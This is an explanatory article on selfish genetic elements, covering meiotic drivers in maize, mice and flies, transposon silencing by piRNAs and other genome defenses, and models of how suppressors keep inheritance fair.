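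Abnormal chromosome 10 in maize, or Ab10, reaches more than half of the offspring by using large blocks of repeated DNA called knobs. It also encodes kinesins, motor proteins that move along the fibers that separate chromosomes during cell division. The kinesins attach to the knobs and pull them quickly toward the ends of the dividing cell. The egg develops from a cell at one end of a row of four, so chromosomes with knobs reach the egg more often than chromosomes without them.

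Presgraves and colleagues report that plants with one copy of Ab10 pass it through the egg to about 70% to 83% of their offspring. An element with that much bias in one sex could spread even if it reduced its carriers' offspring by about 17% to 25%. Yet only about 6% of maize lines have Ab10. Plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen, which prevents Ab10 from spreading to all plants.

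The mouse driver *R2d2* is a stretch of chromosome 2 with many copies of a 127,000-letter DNA segment. In *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion*, Didion, Morgan and colleagues (2015) examined 5,499 offspring of mice that had these copies on only one chromosome of the pair. Fathers passed *R2d2* to 930 offspring and the alternative version to 929. Mothers passed *R2d2* to anywhere from about half to 95% of their offspring, depending on the mother's other genes.

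The researchers also found a mutation that removed most of the copies, and inheritance from mothers with the mutation was fair again. This is good evidence that the extra copies themselves cause the bias. *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* adds that the loss, from about 34 copies to 11, led to larger litters.

Clark, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *An egg-sabotaging mechanism drives non-Mendelian transmission in mice*, offer an explanation for the embryo deaths, which shouldn't happen if *R2d2* simply moved into the egg. They found that the chromosome with *R2d2* lines up at random, so it should go to the polar body half the time. When it is headed for the polar body, though, it lags behind as the chromosomes separate and tends to stay in the egg. The egg then has both versions of chromosome 2, and the embryo dies. The surviving offspring come mostly from eggs that were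 already going to receive *R2d2*.

*R2d2* is therefore partly a killer, and it could have the same break-even problem. In *R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2016), mothers that passed on *R2d2* unequally had an average of 6.5 pups per litter, compared with 8.1 for other mothers. If half the pups inherit *R2d2*, a litter of 8.1 contains about four pups with it, and a litter of 6.5 contains as many only if about 62% inherit it.

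The mothers with unequal inheritance passed on significantly more copies per litter than those with fair inheritance. Surviving embryos may have benefited from the deaths of their siblings, which would be compensation. But there were only 38 of these mothers and the statistical evidence was modest (*P* = 0.032), so it isn't clear how large the gain is.

The spread of *R2d2* is much better documented. The Diversity Outbred mice are a laboratory population descended from eight inbred strains, and breeders choose the matings to limit the effects of selection and chance on gene frequencies. Over 13 generations, the frequency of *R2d2* rose from 0.18 to 0.62. In 1,000 simulations without drive, it never exceeded 0.26. In another breeding population, it rose from 0.50 to 0.85 in ten generations, and by the fifteenth every copy of the chromosome carried it. The median time to reach that point by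 chance was 184 generations.

*Diversity Outbred Mice at 21* reports that the colony's breeders tested the pups' DNA and chose parents without *R2d2*, which removed it from the colony by generation 22. Until then, drive had been reducing genetic variety along a large part of one chromosome, although the colony was maintained specifically to preserve that variety.

In wild mice, the average frequency of *R2d2* is only about 0.14, ranging from 0 to 0.67 between populations. Didion and colleagues call this surprising at first sight, because *R2d2* takes over so quickly in the laboratory. Differences in the other genes that affect its transmission could partly explain this.

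### Copying into the partner chromosome

Homing genes avoid the break-even problem because they don't need to destroy any gametes. One example is VDE, the yeast element from Goddard and colleagues' experiment. VDE's enzyme cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell copies VDE into the cut while repairing it.

If this conversion succeeds in a fraction *h* of the cells that enter meiosis, the gene reaches

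*k* = (1 + *h*)/2

of the spores. The 74% measured for VDE corresponds to a success rate of about 48%. If every conversion succeeded, all the spores would have the gene, and there would be just as many spores as before.

Conversion can fail because a cell can also repair a break by joining the cut ends without copying anything. This sometimes changes the DNA at the cut, and if the enzyme no longer recognizes the site, the chromosome becomes resistant.

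Copying also requires the DNA on either side of the gap to match. In a mosquito test described by Larracuente and colleagues, a difference of about 9% in this flanking DNA roughly halved the rate of copying of an engineered homing gene. A homing gene may therefore spread more slowly in a genetically varied wild population than in a uniform laboratory strain.

### Why the parts of a driver must stay together

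*Segregation Distorter* works only if its killer gene sits on the same chromosome as the insensitive *Responder*. Recombination, which exchanges pieces between paired chromosomes, can separate them. One resulting chromosome has the killer gene and a sensitive *Responder*, a combination geneticists call "suicide" because the chromosome destroys itself. The other is resistant but has no killer gene, so it survives without helping the killer gene spread.

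Suppose that a carrier's two chromosomes recombine between the killer and the target in a fraction *r* of its gametes, and that every gamete with a sensitive target dies. The survivors all have the resistant target, but only a fraction 1 − *r* of them also have the killer. For the killer gene, then,

*k* = 1 − *r*

If the two genes are close together and *r* is 0.01, the killer reaches 99% of the survivors. If they are on different chromosomes, *r* is 0.5 and the killer reaches only half, the same as any ordinary gene. The killer then has no advantage to offset the harm it does to its carriers, even with full compensation for the dead gametes. Presgraves and colleagues call the need for close linkage a "linkage sieve", because a driver can't invade a population if its two functions are inherited independently.

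A *wtf* driver meets this requirement because a single gene encodes both the poison and the antidote. Drivers made of several genes often sit in inversions, stretches of chromosome that run in the opposite direction from usual. When an inverted chromosome pairs with an ordinary one, an exchange inside the inversion usually produces chromosomes with missing or duplicated pieces. These chromosomes rarely lead to healthy offspring, so the driver's parts stay together.

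An inversion can arise after the driver does. Once a driver is present in a population, selection favors changes that strengthen it or reduce recombination around it. Such changes have evolved independently in maize, flies, mice and *Neurospora*. The *t* haplotype has five inversions, and Ab10 has two. Ab10 also combines two separate drive systems, each with its own type of knob and its own kinesin.

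The lack of recombination harms the driver in the long term. On an ordinary chromosome, recombination can separate a harmful mutation from the useful genes next to it, so selection can remove the mutation alone. Inside an inversion, the mutation is passed on with the driver. Driver chromosomes could still recombine with one another in individuals that have two copies, but such individuals are uncommon while the driver is rare, and with many *t* haplotypes they die or are sterile.

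Presgraves and colleagues cite genome sequences showing that *Segregation Distorter*, the *t* haplotype and similar drivers in monkeyflowers and *Neurospora* carry extra harmful mutations. Because these mutations cause some of the harm, it is hard to measure how much comes from the drive itself.

The damage can stop a driver from taking over. Suppose that a *t* haplotype is harmless in one copy and lethal in two, and that carrier males pass it to a share *m* of their offspring. In a large, randomly mating population, the fraction of adults carrying it should settle at

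1 − √(1/*m* − 1)

The model predicts that two thirds of mice will have the *t* haplotype when *m* is 0.90, and about 77% when *m* is 0.95. In real populations, however, at most about 30% of mice have it, and some populations have none. Larracuente and colleagues note that many earlier models also overestimated this share. They describe a newer model that follows mice across space and includes various ecological factors, and its results fit the measurements.

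### Elements that gain from one sex

Some elements gain by favoring one sex because they reach the next generation only through that sex. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA, which most animals and plants inherit only from their mothers. A mitochondrial mutation that disables a plant's pollen therefore doesn't reduce its own transmission, and it can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects, also pass from mother to offspring. In some insects, eggs from uninfected females fail to develop if an infected male fertilizes them, while infected females can reproduce with either kind of male. This gives infected females an advantage, but it is small when the infection is rare, because few uninfected females then mate with infected males.

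Drivers on sex chromosomes can change the sex ratio of offspring. In mammals and fruit flies, females normally have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so sperm with an X produce daughters and sperm with a Y produce sons. If a driver on the X disables Y-bearing sperm, a male that carries it has mostly daughters. In *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked gene called *Dox* can raise the share of daughters above 80%.

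Presgraves and colleagues count more than 20 independent sex-linked drivers in *Drosophila*, but only one on the other chromosomes. Some of this difference probably arises because a family of daughters is easy to notice, while other kinds of drive often have no visible effect. In humans, according to Larracuente and colleagues, most claims of biased inheritance are preliminary or conflicting, and whether it occurs at all is still unknown.

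But there are also biological reasons to expect more drive on sex chromosomes. The X and Y hardly recombine, so a driver's parts stay together without an inversion. They also have very different sequences, so a killer on one has many possible targets on the other.

In 1967, the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that this kind of drive could eliminate a population. If a Y chromosome disables all X-bearing sperm without reducing the number of offspring a male has, its carriers have only sons, who all inherit it. While this Y is rare, each carrier leaves twice as many sons as an ordinary male, so R is 2.

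The table shows what happens if one male in 1,000 starts with this Y, mating is random and each female has two offspring.

| Generation | Females | Males | Share of males with the driving Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 970 | 1,001 | 3% |
| 8 | 783 | 983 | 20% |
| 10 | 412 | 834 | 51% |
| 12 | 67 | 340 | 80% |
| 14 | 1 | 25 | 94% |

For the first five generations, the population looks almost normal. By generation 15, no females are left. If females had more surviving offspring, the population would last somewhat longer, but the share of females would still fall toward zero. The driving Y keeps its advantage over ordinary Y chromosomes even as the population collapses, so nothing in this process slows it down.

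An equally strong driver on the X spreads more slowly, with an R of about 1.28 while it is rare, because only a third of X chromosomes are in males, where the drive takes place. At first, the extra daughters may make the population grow, since the number of females usually limits how many offspring it can produce. The population is in danger later, when there are too few males to fertilize the females.

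Even strong sex-chromosome drive can be hard to find in nature. Most *D. simulans* males with *Dox* have normal numbers of sons because a gene on another chromosome silences *Dox*.

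## How do genomes recognise and silence transposons?

Cut-and-paste transposons and retrotransposons both depend on RNA that the cell makes from transposon DNA. A genome can therefore stop a transposon without removing it, by preventing the cell from making or using that RNA, a process called silencing.

To silence transposons, the cell has to tell them apart from genes. This is difficult because both are DNA and the same machinery reads both. A defense that misses a transposon lets it keep multiplying, while one that mistakes a gene for a transposon silences a gene the organism may need. Some defenses keep a record of transposons that invaded earlier, others rely on proteins that each bind a particular sequence, and others respond to traces that copying leaves in the DNA.

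### Silencing by short RNAs

In animals, the main record of earlier invaders is a set of piRNAs, RNA molecules 23 to 29 letters long. Each piRNA binds to a protein of the Piwi family and guides it to RNA whose letters pair with its own.

Most piRNAs come from regions of the genome called piRNA clusters, which consist largely of transposon remains. Kofler (2019), in *Dynamics of Transposable Element Invasions with piRNA Clusters*, puts their share of the fruit fly genome at about 3.5%. In flies, silencing works roughly as follows:

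1. The cell copies a cluster into long RNA molecules and cuts them into piRNAs. If a transposon has landed in the cluster, some of these piRNAs match it.
2. Outside the nucleus, a Piwi-family protein called Aubergine uses the piRNAs to find the transposon's RNA and cuts it. The cell can then no longer make transposase or reverse transcriptase from that RNA.
3. Some of the fragments become new piRNAs, which a second protein, AGO3, picks up. They match RNA from the cluster, and AGO3 cuts this RNA into more piRNAs for Aubergine. Biologists call this loop the ping-pong cycle.
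4. A third protein, Piwi itself, carries piRNAs into the nucleus. Where it finds matching RNA, it causes the cell to pack the transposon's DNA so tightly that the cell rarely reads it.

The ping-pong cycle uses the transposon's own RNA to make piRNAs, so it should produce the most piRNAs against the transposons that are currently active.

The P element seems to be a partial exception to these steps. Its gene contains introns, stretches that the cell must cut out of the RNA before it can make the protein, transposase. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based host defense* (Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler, 2024) found that flies with many P-element piRNAs still made plenty of P-element RNA but stopped removing its third intron, so they couldn't make working transposase. Earlier crosses by other researchers suggested that piRNAs also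 reduce the amount of P-element RNA, so the question is still open.

### Inheritance through the egg

A fly inherits part of this defense from its mother, who puts piRNAs into the egg. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, these piRNAs probably start the ping-pong cycle in the offspring and determine which parts of the genome produce piRNAs. The offspring thus inherit a record of past transposon invasions as RNA, in addition to their DNA.

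The sterile crosses that led to the discovery of the P element show what happens without this record. The offspring were often sterile if the father was wild and the mother came from a laboratory strain, but fertile if it was the other way around. Daughters from both crosses get one set of chromosomes from each strain, so they carry the same mixture of genes and P elements. The main difference is that a wild mother's egg contains piRNAs against the P element and a laboratory mother's doesn't, so in the laboratory mother's offspring the father's P elements can move and break chromosomes.

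The damage depends on temperature. Kofler, Nolte and Schlötterer (2022), in *The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level of the P-element*, note that shrunken ovaries are very common at about 29°C but rare below 24°C. The P element is also more active at higher temperatures, which supports the view that its movement causes the sterility.

The same one-way sterility appeared in *Drosophila simulans* after the P element reached that species. Yoshitake and colleagues also describe some resistant strains whose daughters have normal ovaries whether the other parent is a susceptible female or a male that usually causes sterility. But Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, found that the amount of P-element piRNA in this species doesn't predict how much sterility occurs. Inheritance through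 the egg explains the direction of the effect well, but the amount of piRNA alone doesn't determine its strength.

### The trap model

If piRNAs from the mother start the defense in each generation, a transposon that has just arrived from another species should meet no resistance. The trap model is the usual explanation for how the first piRNAs against it arise. The new transposon multiplies freely, inserting copies around the genome, until one happens to land in a piRNA cluster. The cell then makes piRNAs from that copy, and they silence all the others.

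Suppose that clusters make up a fraction *f* of the genome and that each insertion lands at random. The average number of insertions up to and including the first one in a cluster is then

1/*f*

If *f* is 3%, the average is about 33 insertions. The number varies a lot by chance. Half the time, 23 or fewer are enough, but about one time in 20 it takes more than 98. Kofler, Nolte and Schlötterer put *f* at only about 0.1% for the clusters of humans, mice and rats, which would mean an average of about 1,000 insertions.

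These figures apply to a single line of descent, and protecting a whole population takes more. The first cluster insertion occurs in one individual, and mating then spreads cluster insertions unevenly, so that some offspring get several and others get none. If individuals have an average of *m* cluster insertions, distributed at random, the share that has none is about

e^(−*m*)

With an average of one, 37% of the population is still unprotected. With an average of four, only about 2% is.

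Kofler simulated this process in populations of 1,000 individuals with clusters making up 3% of the genome. The invasions went through three phases. At first the transposon multiplied almost without restraint. It slowed down when nearly every individual had at least one cluster insertion, by which time the average was about 3.8 cluster insertions per individual. These insertions were at many different sites and each one was rare, so the transposon could become active again in individuals that inherited none. It stopped permanently only when every copy of one chromosome in the population carried the same cluster insertion.

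A faster transposon reached the second phase sooner but didn't end up with many more copies. Cluster size affected the final copy number far more. In Charlesworth and Charlesworth's model, by contrast, selection alone limits the transposon, and the final copy number depends on how fast it copies itself.

If an individual needs four cluster insertions and clusters make up 3.5% of the genome, it will have about 114 insertions in total, or 57 per set of chromosomes. This is within the range of 52 to 162 per set that Kofler's simulations of *D. melanogaster* predicted. The observed numbers for transposons active in the germline were slightly below this range.

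The prediction failed for transposons that are active in the cells around the germline. A single cluster called *flamenco*, which makes up only about 0.15% of the genome, controls most of these. The simulations predicted 568 to 848 copies per set of chromosomes, but real flies have far fewer. Either these transposons land in *flamenco* more often than expected by chance, or they do more harm, or something else helps to silence them.

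Kofler also modelled transposons that harm their hosts. Without clusters, a transposon usually disappeared or drove the population extinct, much as in Huang and Lee's simulations. With clusters, populations survived under a much wider range of conditions. When each copy was moderately harmful, the number of copies sometimes stabilised even though only some individuals had a cluster insertion. Selection and silencing then together limited the transposon, which remained active indefinitely.

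### Experimental invasions

Researchers have since tested the model by letting the P element invade laboratory flies and tracking its copies and the piRNAs that target it. Kofler, Nolte and Schlötterer followed *Drosophila simulans* populations in warm and cold conditions. Selvaraju and colleagues used *D. erecta*, a species that doesn't naturally have the P element. Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, used a *D. melanogaster* strain that lacked the element.

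| Populations | Copies per set of chromosomes | When the increase slowed or stopped | Effective piRNA defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D. simulans*, warm (three) | 13–17 | Generation 20 | Yes |
| *D. simulans*, cold (three) | 12–22 | Generations 60–70 | Yes |
| *D. erecta* (two of three) | 27 and 37 | Around generation 20 | Yes |
| *D. erecta* (the third) | 151 | Never | No |
| *D. melanogaster* (two of three) | 20–26 | Generations 35–40 | Yes |
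| *D. melanogaster* (the third) | About 7 | Generations 35–40 | No |

In most populations, piRNAs against the P element appeared at about the time it stopped spreading. This happened within a few dozen generations, which is fast for evolution, but by then every fly had accumulated dozens of P elements.

The comparison between warm and cold conditions supports the trap model in one respect. Before piRNAs appeared, the P element gained copies about three times as fast in the warm populations as in the cold ones, yet both groups ended up with about 15 copies per set of chromosomes. In the worked example of the selection model, tripling the net copying rate would have tripled the number of copies.

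The trap model fits the copy numbers less well. When it assumed that insertions were harmless, it predicted 75 copies in the warm populations and 53 in the cold ones. To account for the 15 observed, the clusters would have had to fill about 20% of the genome. Kofler and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that each insertion outside a cluster reduces the host's number of offspring by 1%. That reduction is about a hundred times the upper limit that the copy-number model implies for established transposons. It may be realistic for an element as active as the P element, but they caution that other models could fit equally well.

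Clusters also seemed to contain too few insertions. The model requires about two per set of chromosomes, or four per fly. With strict criteria, Kofler and colleagues found an average of 0.21 to 0.24 per set, which would leave more than 60% of flies without any and so unprotected. With the most generous criteria, they found 1.58 to 1.81, which would leave about 3% to 4% unprotected. The repetitive DNA in clusters makes insertions hard to locate, so the shortage is weaker evidence against the model than the strict count suggests.

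The *D. erecta* population with 151 copies is a bigger problem for the model. It had P elements in its piRNA clusters, but the ping-pong cycle never started against the P element, though it worked normally against other transposons. By generation 62, so few females were emerging that the researchers could no longer maintain the population. They rescued it by mating its females with males without the P element. An insertion in a cluster therefore doesn't guarantee an effective defense, and a population can come close to extinction when the defense fails by chance.

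In the third *D. melanogaster* population, incomplete copies of the P element probably stopped it before the flies developed a defense. Only about 2% of the P element copies in this population were complete, compared with 50% to 58% in the other two. The rest had lost parts of the DNA sequence, and most were probably non-autonomous, relying on transposase made by complete copies. Some may produce a defective transposase that interferes with the working one. Beaumont and colleagues conclude that the incomplete copies outcompeted the complete ones until little transposase was left.

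### Memory outside the clusters

*The composition of piRNA clusters in Drosophila melanogaster deviates from expectations under the trap model* (Wierzbicki and Kofler, 2023) reviews direct evidence that clusters can act as traps. A single insertion in some clusters can silence matching sequences elsewhere, and an artificial sequence placed in a cluster produces matching piRNAs. In one strain of flies, the transposon *ZAM* became active again because the *flamenco* cluster had lost a copy of it. The flies later silenced *ZAM* again, probably because it had inserted into another cluster.

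However, removing three major piRNA clusters from the fly genome didn't activate any transposons. Kofler and colleagues also cite research on koalas in which piRNAs against an invading element appeared before it had inserted into a cluster.

Wierzbicki and Kofler devised another test. If the first cluster insertion stops a transposon, nearly every transposon family should have between one and 14 insertions in clusters, no matter how common it is elsewhere. In five strains of *D. melanogaster*, they found that some families had none and others had far more than 14. Families that were common in the rest of the genome were also common in the clusters, as would be expected if landing in a cluster did not stop a transposon.

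Part of the explanation may be that transposon copies outside the clusters also produce piRNAs. The researchers estimate that 2% to 5% of transposon copies do this. Nearly all the families missing from the clusters had at least one such copy. Once a mother passes on piRNAs against a transposon, they may turn more of its copies into sources of piRNAs, and the original cluster insertion may no longer be needed.

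This doesn't explain why some families have so many cluster insertions. Clusters may change location over time, or only parts of them may work as traps. The simple trap model is therefore probably incomplete rather than wrong. A cluster insertion can start the defense but isn't always enough, and other triggers may exist.

### Harm to neighboring genes

Silencing can also affect genes near a transposon. Tight packing tends to spread along the chromosome, because proteins that bind to packed DNA recruit enzymes that pack the DNA next to it. piRNA production can spread too. Wierzbicki and Kofler identified the active copies outside clusters by looking for piRNAs from the DNA on either side of them. If that DNA contains a gene, the cell may read it less often or make piRNAs against it.

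In the copy-number model, silencing lowers *u*, the rate at which each copy produces new ones, but it can raise *c*, the harm a copy does at its location. A silenced transposon next to an important gene could be worse for the organism than an active one in the same place. Silencing can still benefit the organism overall, because far fewer new copies arise elsewhere in the genome.

### Proteins that match one transposon

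Mammals also make proteins that recognize transposons directly. A zinc finger is a small loop of protein that binds to a few letters of DNA, and a row of them can recognize a longer sequence. KRAB zinc-finger proteins have a row of these fingers and a part called the KRAB domain, which causes the cell to pack the DNA where the protein binds. Blumenstiel reports that mammalian genomes contain hundreds of genes for these proteins, which each have from a few to dozens of fingers. Many of the proteins bind to transposons.

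Jacobs, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *An evolutionary arms race between KRAB zinc-finger genes ZNF91/93 and SVA/L1 retrotransposons*, searched for the proteins that silence two human retrotransposons, L1 and SVA. SVA occurs only in apes and, like Alu, depends on L1's enzymes. In mouse cells that contained a human chromosome, retrotransposons that human cells normally silence became active, presumably because mice lack the primate proteins that recognize them. The researchers then tested primate proteins in mouse cells and found that ZNF91 silenced SVA and ZNF93 silenced L1.

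They also found that the gene for ZNF91 is older than SVA, but the protein could silence SVA only after a series of changes between 8 and 12 million years ago. ZNF93 silenced L1 until about 12.5 million years ago, when one L1 lineage escaped silencing by losing 129 DNA letters that included the protein's binding site. The L1 copies still active in humans descend from that lineage.

A protein like this can act as soon as the cell makes it, without waiting for an insertion in a cluster. But each one works against only a few kinds of transposon, and adapting it to a new one can take millions of years. Transposons can then escape by losing or changing the sequence the protein binds. The P element spread through a whole species in a few decades, so a defense that has to evolve a new protein would be much too slow to stop a similar invasion.

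KRAB zinc-finger proteins can also silence genes, because they bind to old, inactive transposon fragments. Blumenstiel gives the example of *Bglap3*, a mouse gene that contains part of a retrotransposon. A KRAB zinc-finger protein binds to this fragment and keeps the gene silent in the liver. This silencing may be useful, but it shows that the protein responds to the sequence whether or not it can still multiply.

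### Traces of copying

Some defenses can recognize a transposon that the species has never encountered. One is the human silencing hub (HUSH), a group of proteins that responds to missing introns. Most human genes contain introns, which the cell removes from the RNA. When reverse transcriptase copies this RNA back into DNA, the new DNA has no introns, so a long stretch of active DNA without introns probably came from RNA.

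In *Genome surveillance by HUSH-mediated silencing of intronless mobile elements*, Seczynska, Bloor and colleagues (2022) put foreign genes into human cells. HUSH silenced a wide range of long genes without introns, even those with little sequence in common. Adding an intron counteracted the silencing, even when the cell couldn't remove the intron from the RNA. HUSH binds to RNA from its target, so it can begin silencing a sequence only when the cell is copying it into RNA.

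A retrotransposon can't easily escape HUSH by picking up an ordinary intron, because the cell would remove the intron from its RNA and the next copy would lack it. Alu, at only about 300 letters, is probably too short for HUSH to recognise. Cut-and-paste transposons can also escape it, because they don't turn RNA back into DNA and so can keep their introns, as the P element does.

Retrotransposon enzymes sometimes copy the RNA of ordinary genes back into the genome, which creates extra copies of those genes without introns. Seczynska and colleagues found that HUSH also silences some of these copies. This can be a loss to the host because a few could have become useful new genes, but the cell has no way to identify those in advance.

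The mold *Neurospora crassa* detects unpaired DNA during meiosis, when matching chromosomes line up. A transposon that has just moved usually has no counterpart on the other chromosome. Blumenstiel describes how the unpaired DNA gives rise to short RNAs that silence every matching sequence. This works only while the insertion is uncommon, because once both parents have it in the same place, the two copies pair like any other DNA.

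The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seems to take the opposite approach. Many of its piRNAs look like random sequences, so together they can match almost any foreign DNA, but they can also match the worm's own genes. According to Blumenstiel, the current explanation is that a second class of short RNAs marks those genes as the worm's own and protects them. This defense works without earlier contact with the invader, but it requires a record of every gene the worm must keep active.

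### Mutating every duplicate

*Neurospora* has another defense, called repeat-induced point mutation, that permanently damages duplicated DNA. It operates in the sexual phase, shortly before meiosis. If a nucleus contains two similar sequences of more than about 400 letters, the cell changes many of the Cs in both to Ts. It often silences the damaged copies as well.

The defense targets duplicates, which any transposon creates when it multiplies, so it doesn't need to recognize the transposon's sequence. It spares a single copy, but once that copy is duplicated, the defense damages both the original and the new copy. A transposon that makes one new copy of itself may therefore have no working copies left after the next sexual generation.

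*RIP* (Galagan and Selker, 2004) reports no intact transposons in the *N. crassa* genome. Many remnants survive, especially near the centers of the chromosomes, but all are full of mutations. None of the other defenses has such a complete record of success.

A drawback of this defense is that it also mutates the mold's own duplicated genes. Duplication is one of the main sources of new genes, because one copy can keep doing the original job while the other changes and takes on another. In *N. crassa*, mutation usually ruins both copies before this can happen. Galagan and Selker found that most, and possibly all, of the mold's related gene pairs had duplicated and diverged before the defense evolved. Since then, the mold has been almost unable to gain new genes by duplication.

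## What keeps inheritance fair when genes can gain by cheating?

The defenses against transposons recognize particular sequences or traces of copying. A meiotic driver may be a single gene that never moves, so most of those defenses would miss it. Even so, in most sexual species studied, most genes reach half of a carrier's offspring.

Inheritance stays fair partly because other genes evolve to suppress drivers. Some ways of reproducing also leave a gene few opportunities to gain at the expense of the rest of the genome.

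### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament. A gene on a different chromosome from a driver, called an unlinked gene, reaches half of the offspring whether or not the driver reaches more than half, so it gains nothing from the drive. But if the driver reduces the number of offspring, fewer copies of the unlinked gene are passed on too. A mutation in that gene that stops the driver therefore tends to spread.

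Most of the genome is unlinked to any given driver, so a suppressor could arise in many places. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) quotes a later passage in which Leigh says that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage". But each suppressor spreads on its own, without the genes literally combining, as long as individuals with it leave more descendants than those without it.

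### When does a costly suppressor spread?

A suppressor can also do its carrier some harm, for example by using energy or silencing the wrong gene. Scott and West modelled the contest between a selfish element and an unlinked suppressor that does such harm.

Suppose the element has already spread to every individual and lowers the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. A suppressor cancels this harm but has a cost of its own, *c*ₛ. Individuals without the suppressor leave 1 − *c* times the normal number of offspring, and individuals with it leave 1 − *c*ₛ. While the suppressor is rare, its frequency is therefore multiplied in each generation by

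(1 − *c*ₛ)/(1 − *c*)

It spreads if *c*ₛ is smaller than *c*, that is, if suppression costs less than the harm it prevents.

The formula also explains why suppressors spread faster against more harmful elements. If the suppressor lowers fitness by 1% and the element lowers it by 20%, the suppressor goes from one in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 22 generations. If the element lowers fitness by only 2%, the same rise takes about 450 generations. An element that lowers fitness by 0.5% is never suppressed, but it also does little damage.

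Whether the element then persists depends on when the suppressor is active. In Scott and West's main model, the suppressor acts only in individuals that carry the element. Once the suppressor is common, the element has lost most of its advantage, but suppression still reduces its carriers' fitness, so the element dies out. If the suppressor is always active, it reduces fitness equally in individuals with and without the element, so the silenced element can stay in the genome indefinitely.

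Scott and West also found that selfish elements tend to evolve toward being suppressed. A mutant version with a stronger bias replaces the original as long as it gains more from the extra bias than it loses from the extra harm. In one of their simulations, an element with bias *t* reached a share (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring and reduced its carriers' fitness by *t*/2, while full suppression reduced fitness by 10%. An element that reaches 55% of the offspring then reduces its carriers' fitness by 5%, too little for a full suppressor to spread. But stronger versions replace it, and once they reach more than 60% of the offspring, the harm exceeds 10% and the suppressor has the advantage. Averaged over 100 runs, both the elements and the suppressors became stronger at first, and then the elements disappeared.

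The third result concerns a contest that never ends because new selfish elements keep arising. Leigh called the genes that gain from a particular distortion a "cabal". Let *θ* be the cabal's share of the genome, and let *q* be the rate at which a gene in the cabal gives rise to a new distorter, divided by the rate at which a gene outside it gives rise to a suppressor. If the distorters are harmful enough for suppressors to spread, the average distortion over the long run is about

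*qθ*/(1 − *θ*)

of what it would be without suppression. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't appear in the formula, because doubling either one doubles the supply of both distorters and suppressors.

Real cabals seem to be small. Scott and West estimate that genes on the Y chromosome, which would gain from an excess of sons, make up about 0.1% of the genome in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In women, X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus, which would gain from an excess of daughters, make up about 4%. If *q* is 1, the average distortion is about 0.1% of its full strength in the flies and 4% in humans.

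Scott and West limited their conclusions to elements that gain by changing a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. They left out transposons and drivers like *Segregation Distorter*, which can spread without changing such a trait. Their results are therefore less relevant to most of the elements described so far than the phrase "parliament of genes" might suggest.

The cited evidence also comes mainly from sex-ratio drivers. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression. In experiments with two fly species, a driver on the X chromosome caused suppression to evolve. Crosses between species can also produce strongly biased sex ratios, apparently because they separate old drivers from their suppressors. In another organism, a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter took over in only about five generations.

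All of this fits the model, but sex-ratio drivers may be unusually easy to suppress. When females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female. A gene that restores the missing sons benefits from this, as well as from preventing any loss of fertility. Suppressors of other drivers don't have this extra advantage.

### Where the majority is weak

Veller studied an ordinary driver that is harmless in one copy and reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *s* in two. If its bias *t* is smaller than *s*, its frequency settles at *p* = *t*/*s*. A suppressor that restores fair inheritance doesn't directly help its first carrier, who has at most the usual number of offspring either way. It gains because fewer of the descendants that inherit it also inherit the driver. For an unlinked suppressor, the advantage per generation is about

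2*p*²(1 − *p*)*ts*

With *t* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1, a carrier passes the driver to 52.5% of its offspring, and the driver settles at a frequency of one half. The suppressor's advantage is then only about 0.125%. A new mutation with this advantage has about a one in 400 chance of becoming established, so almost all suppressors of this driver disappear by chance.

Suppressors close to the driver are more likely to become established. If one arises on a chromosome without the driver, it stays with the harmless allele for many generations, which gives it an advantage of about *p*²*s*, or 2.5% in this example. If it arises on the driver's own chromosome, it remains linked to the harmful allele and almost certainly disappears. Averaged over both cases, its chance of becoming established is about one in 40, ten times that of an unlinked suppressor.

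There are usually many more unlinked genes, but that may not make up the difference. In Veller's simplest case, with *n* chromosomes of equal length and no recombination, most suppression comes from unlinked genes only if

*n* > 1 + 1/(2*t*)

A driver with *t* = 0.5 meets this condition in any species with more than two different chromosomes, but one with *t* = 0.05 meets it only in species with more than 11. Veller writes that "the party, not the parliament, of genes" may police weak drive.

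Suppressors can also reduce their carriers' fitness, which makes the majority weaker still. In the same example, a suppressor that reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.2% can't spread from an unlinked position, while a tightly linked one could spread even if it reduced offspring by ten times as much. Flies can resist *Segregation Distorter* by losing the *Responder* repeats it targets, but Veller cites an experiment in which losing an array of repeated DNA reduced fitness.

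Genes near a driver can also gain by strengthening it, because they are usually inherited with it and share its transmission advantage. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, analyzed drivers that are lethal in two copies. He found that rare suppressors always increase, even partial ones, but that enhancers also increase if they are linked tightly enough to the driver. Enhancers can therefore accumulate on the driver's chromosome while suppressors spread elsewhere in the genome.

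The supply of suppressors may be limited as well. In Scott and West's formula, if suppressors arise at a tenth of the rate of distorters, a cabal of 4% maintains about 42% of the full distortion instead of 4%. How a driver works can also limit which mutations suppress it. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* points out that a mutation can suppress a killer driver by blocking both the poison and the antidote or only the poison, but one that blocks only the antidote leaves the spores to poison themselves.

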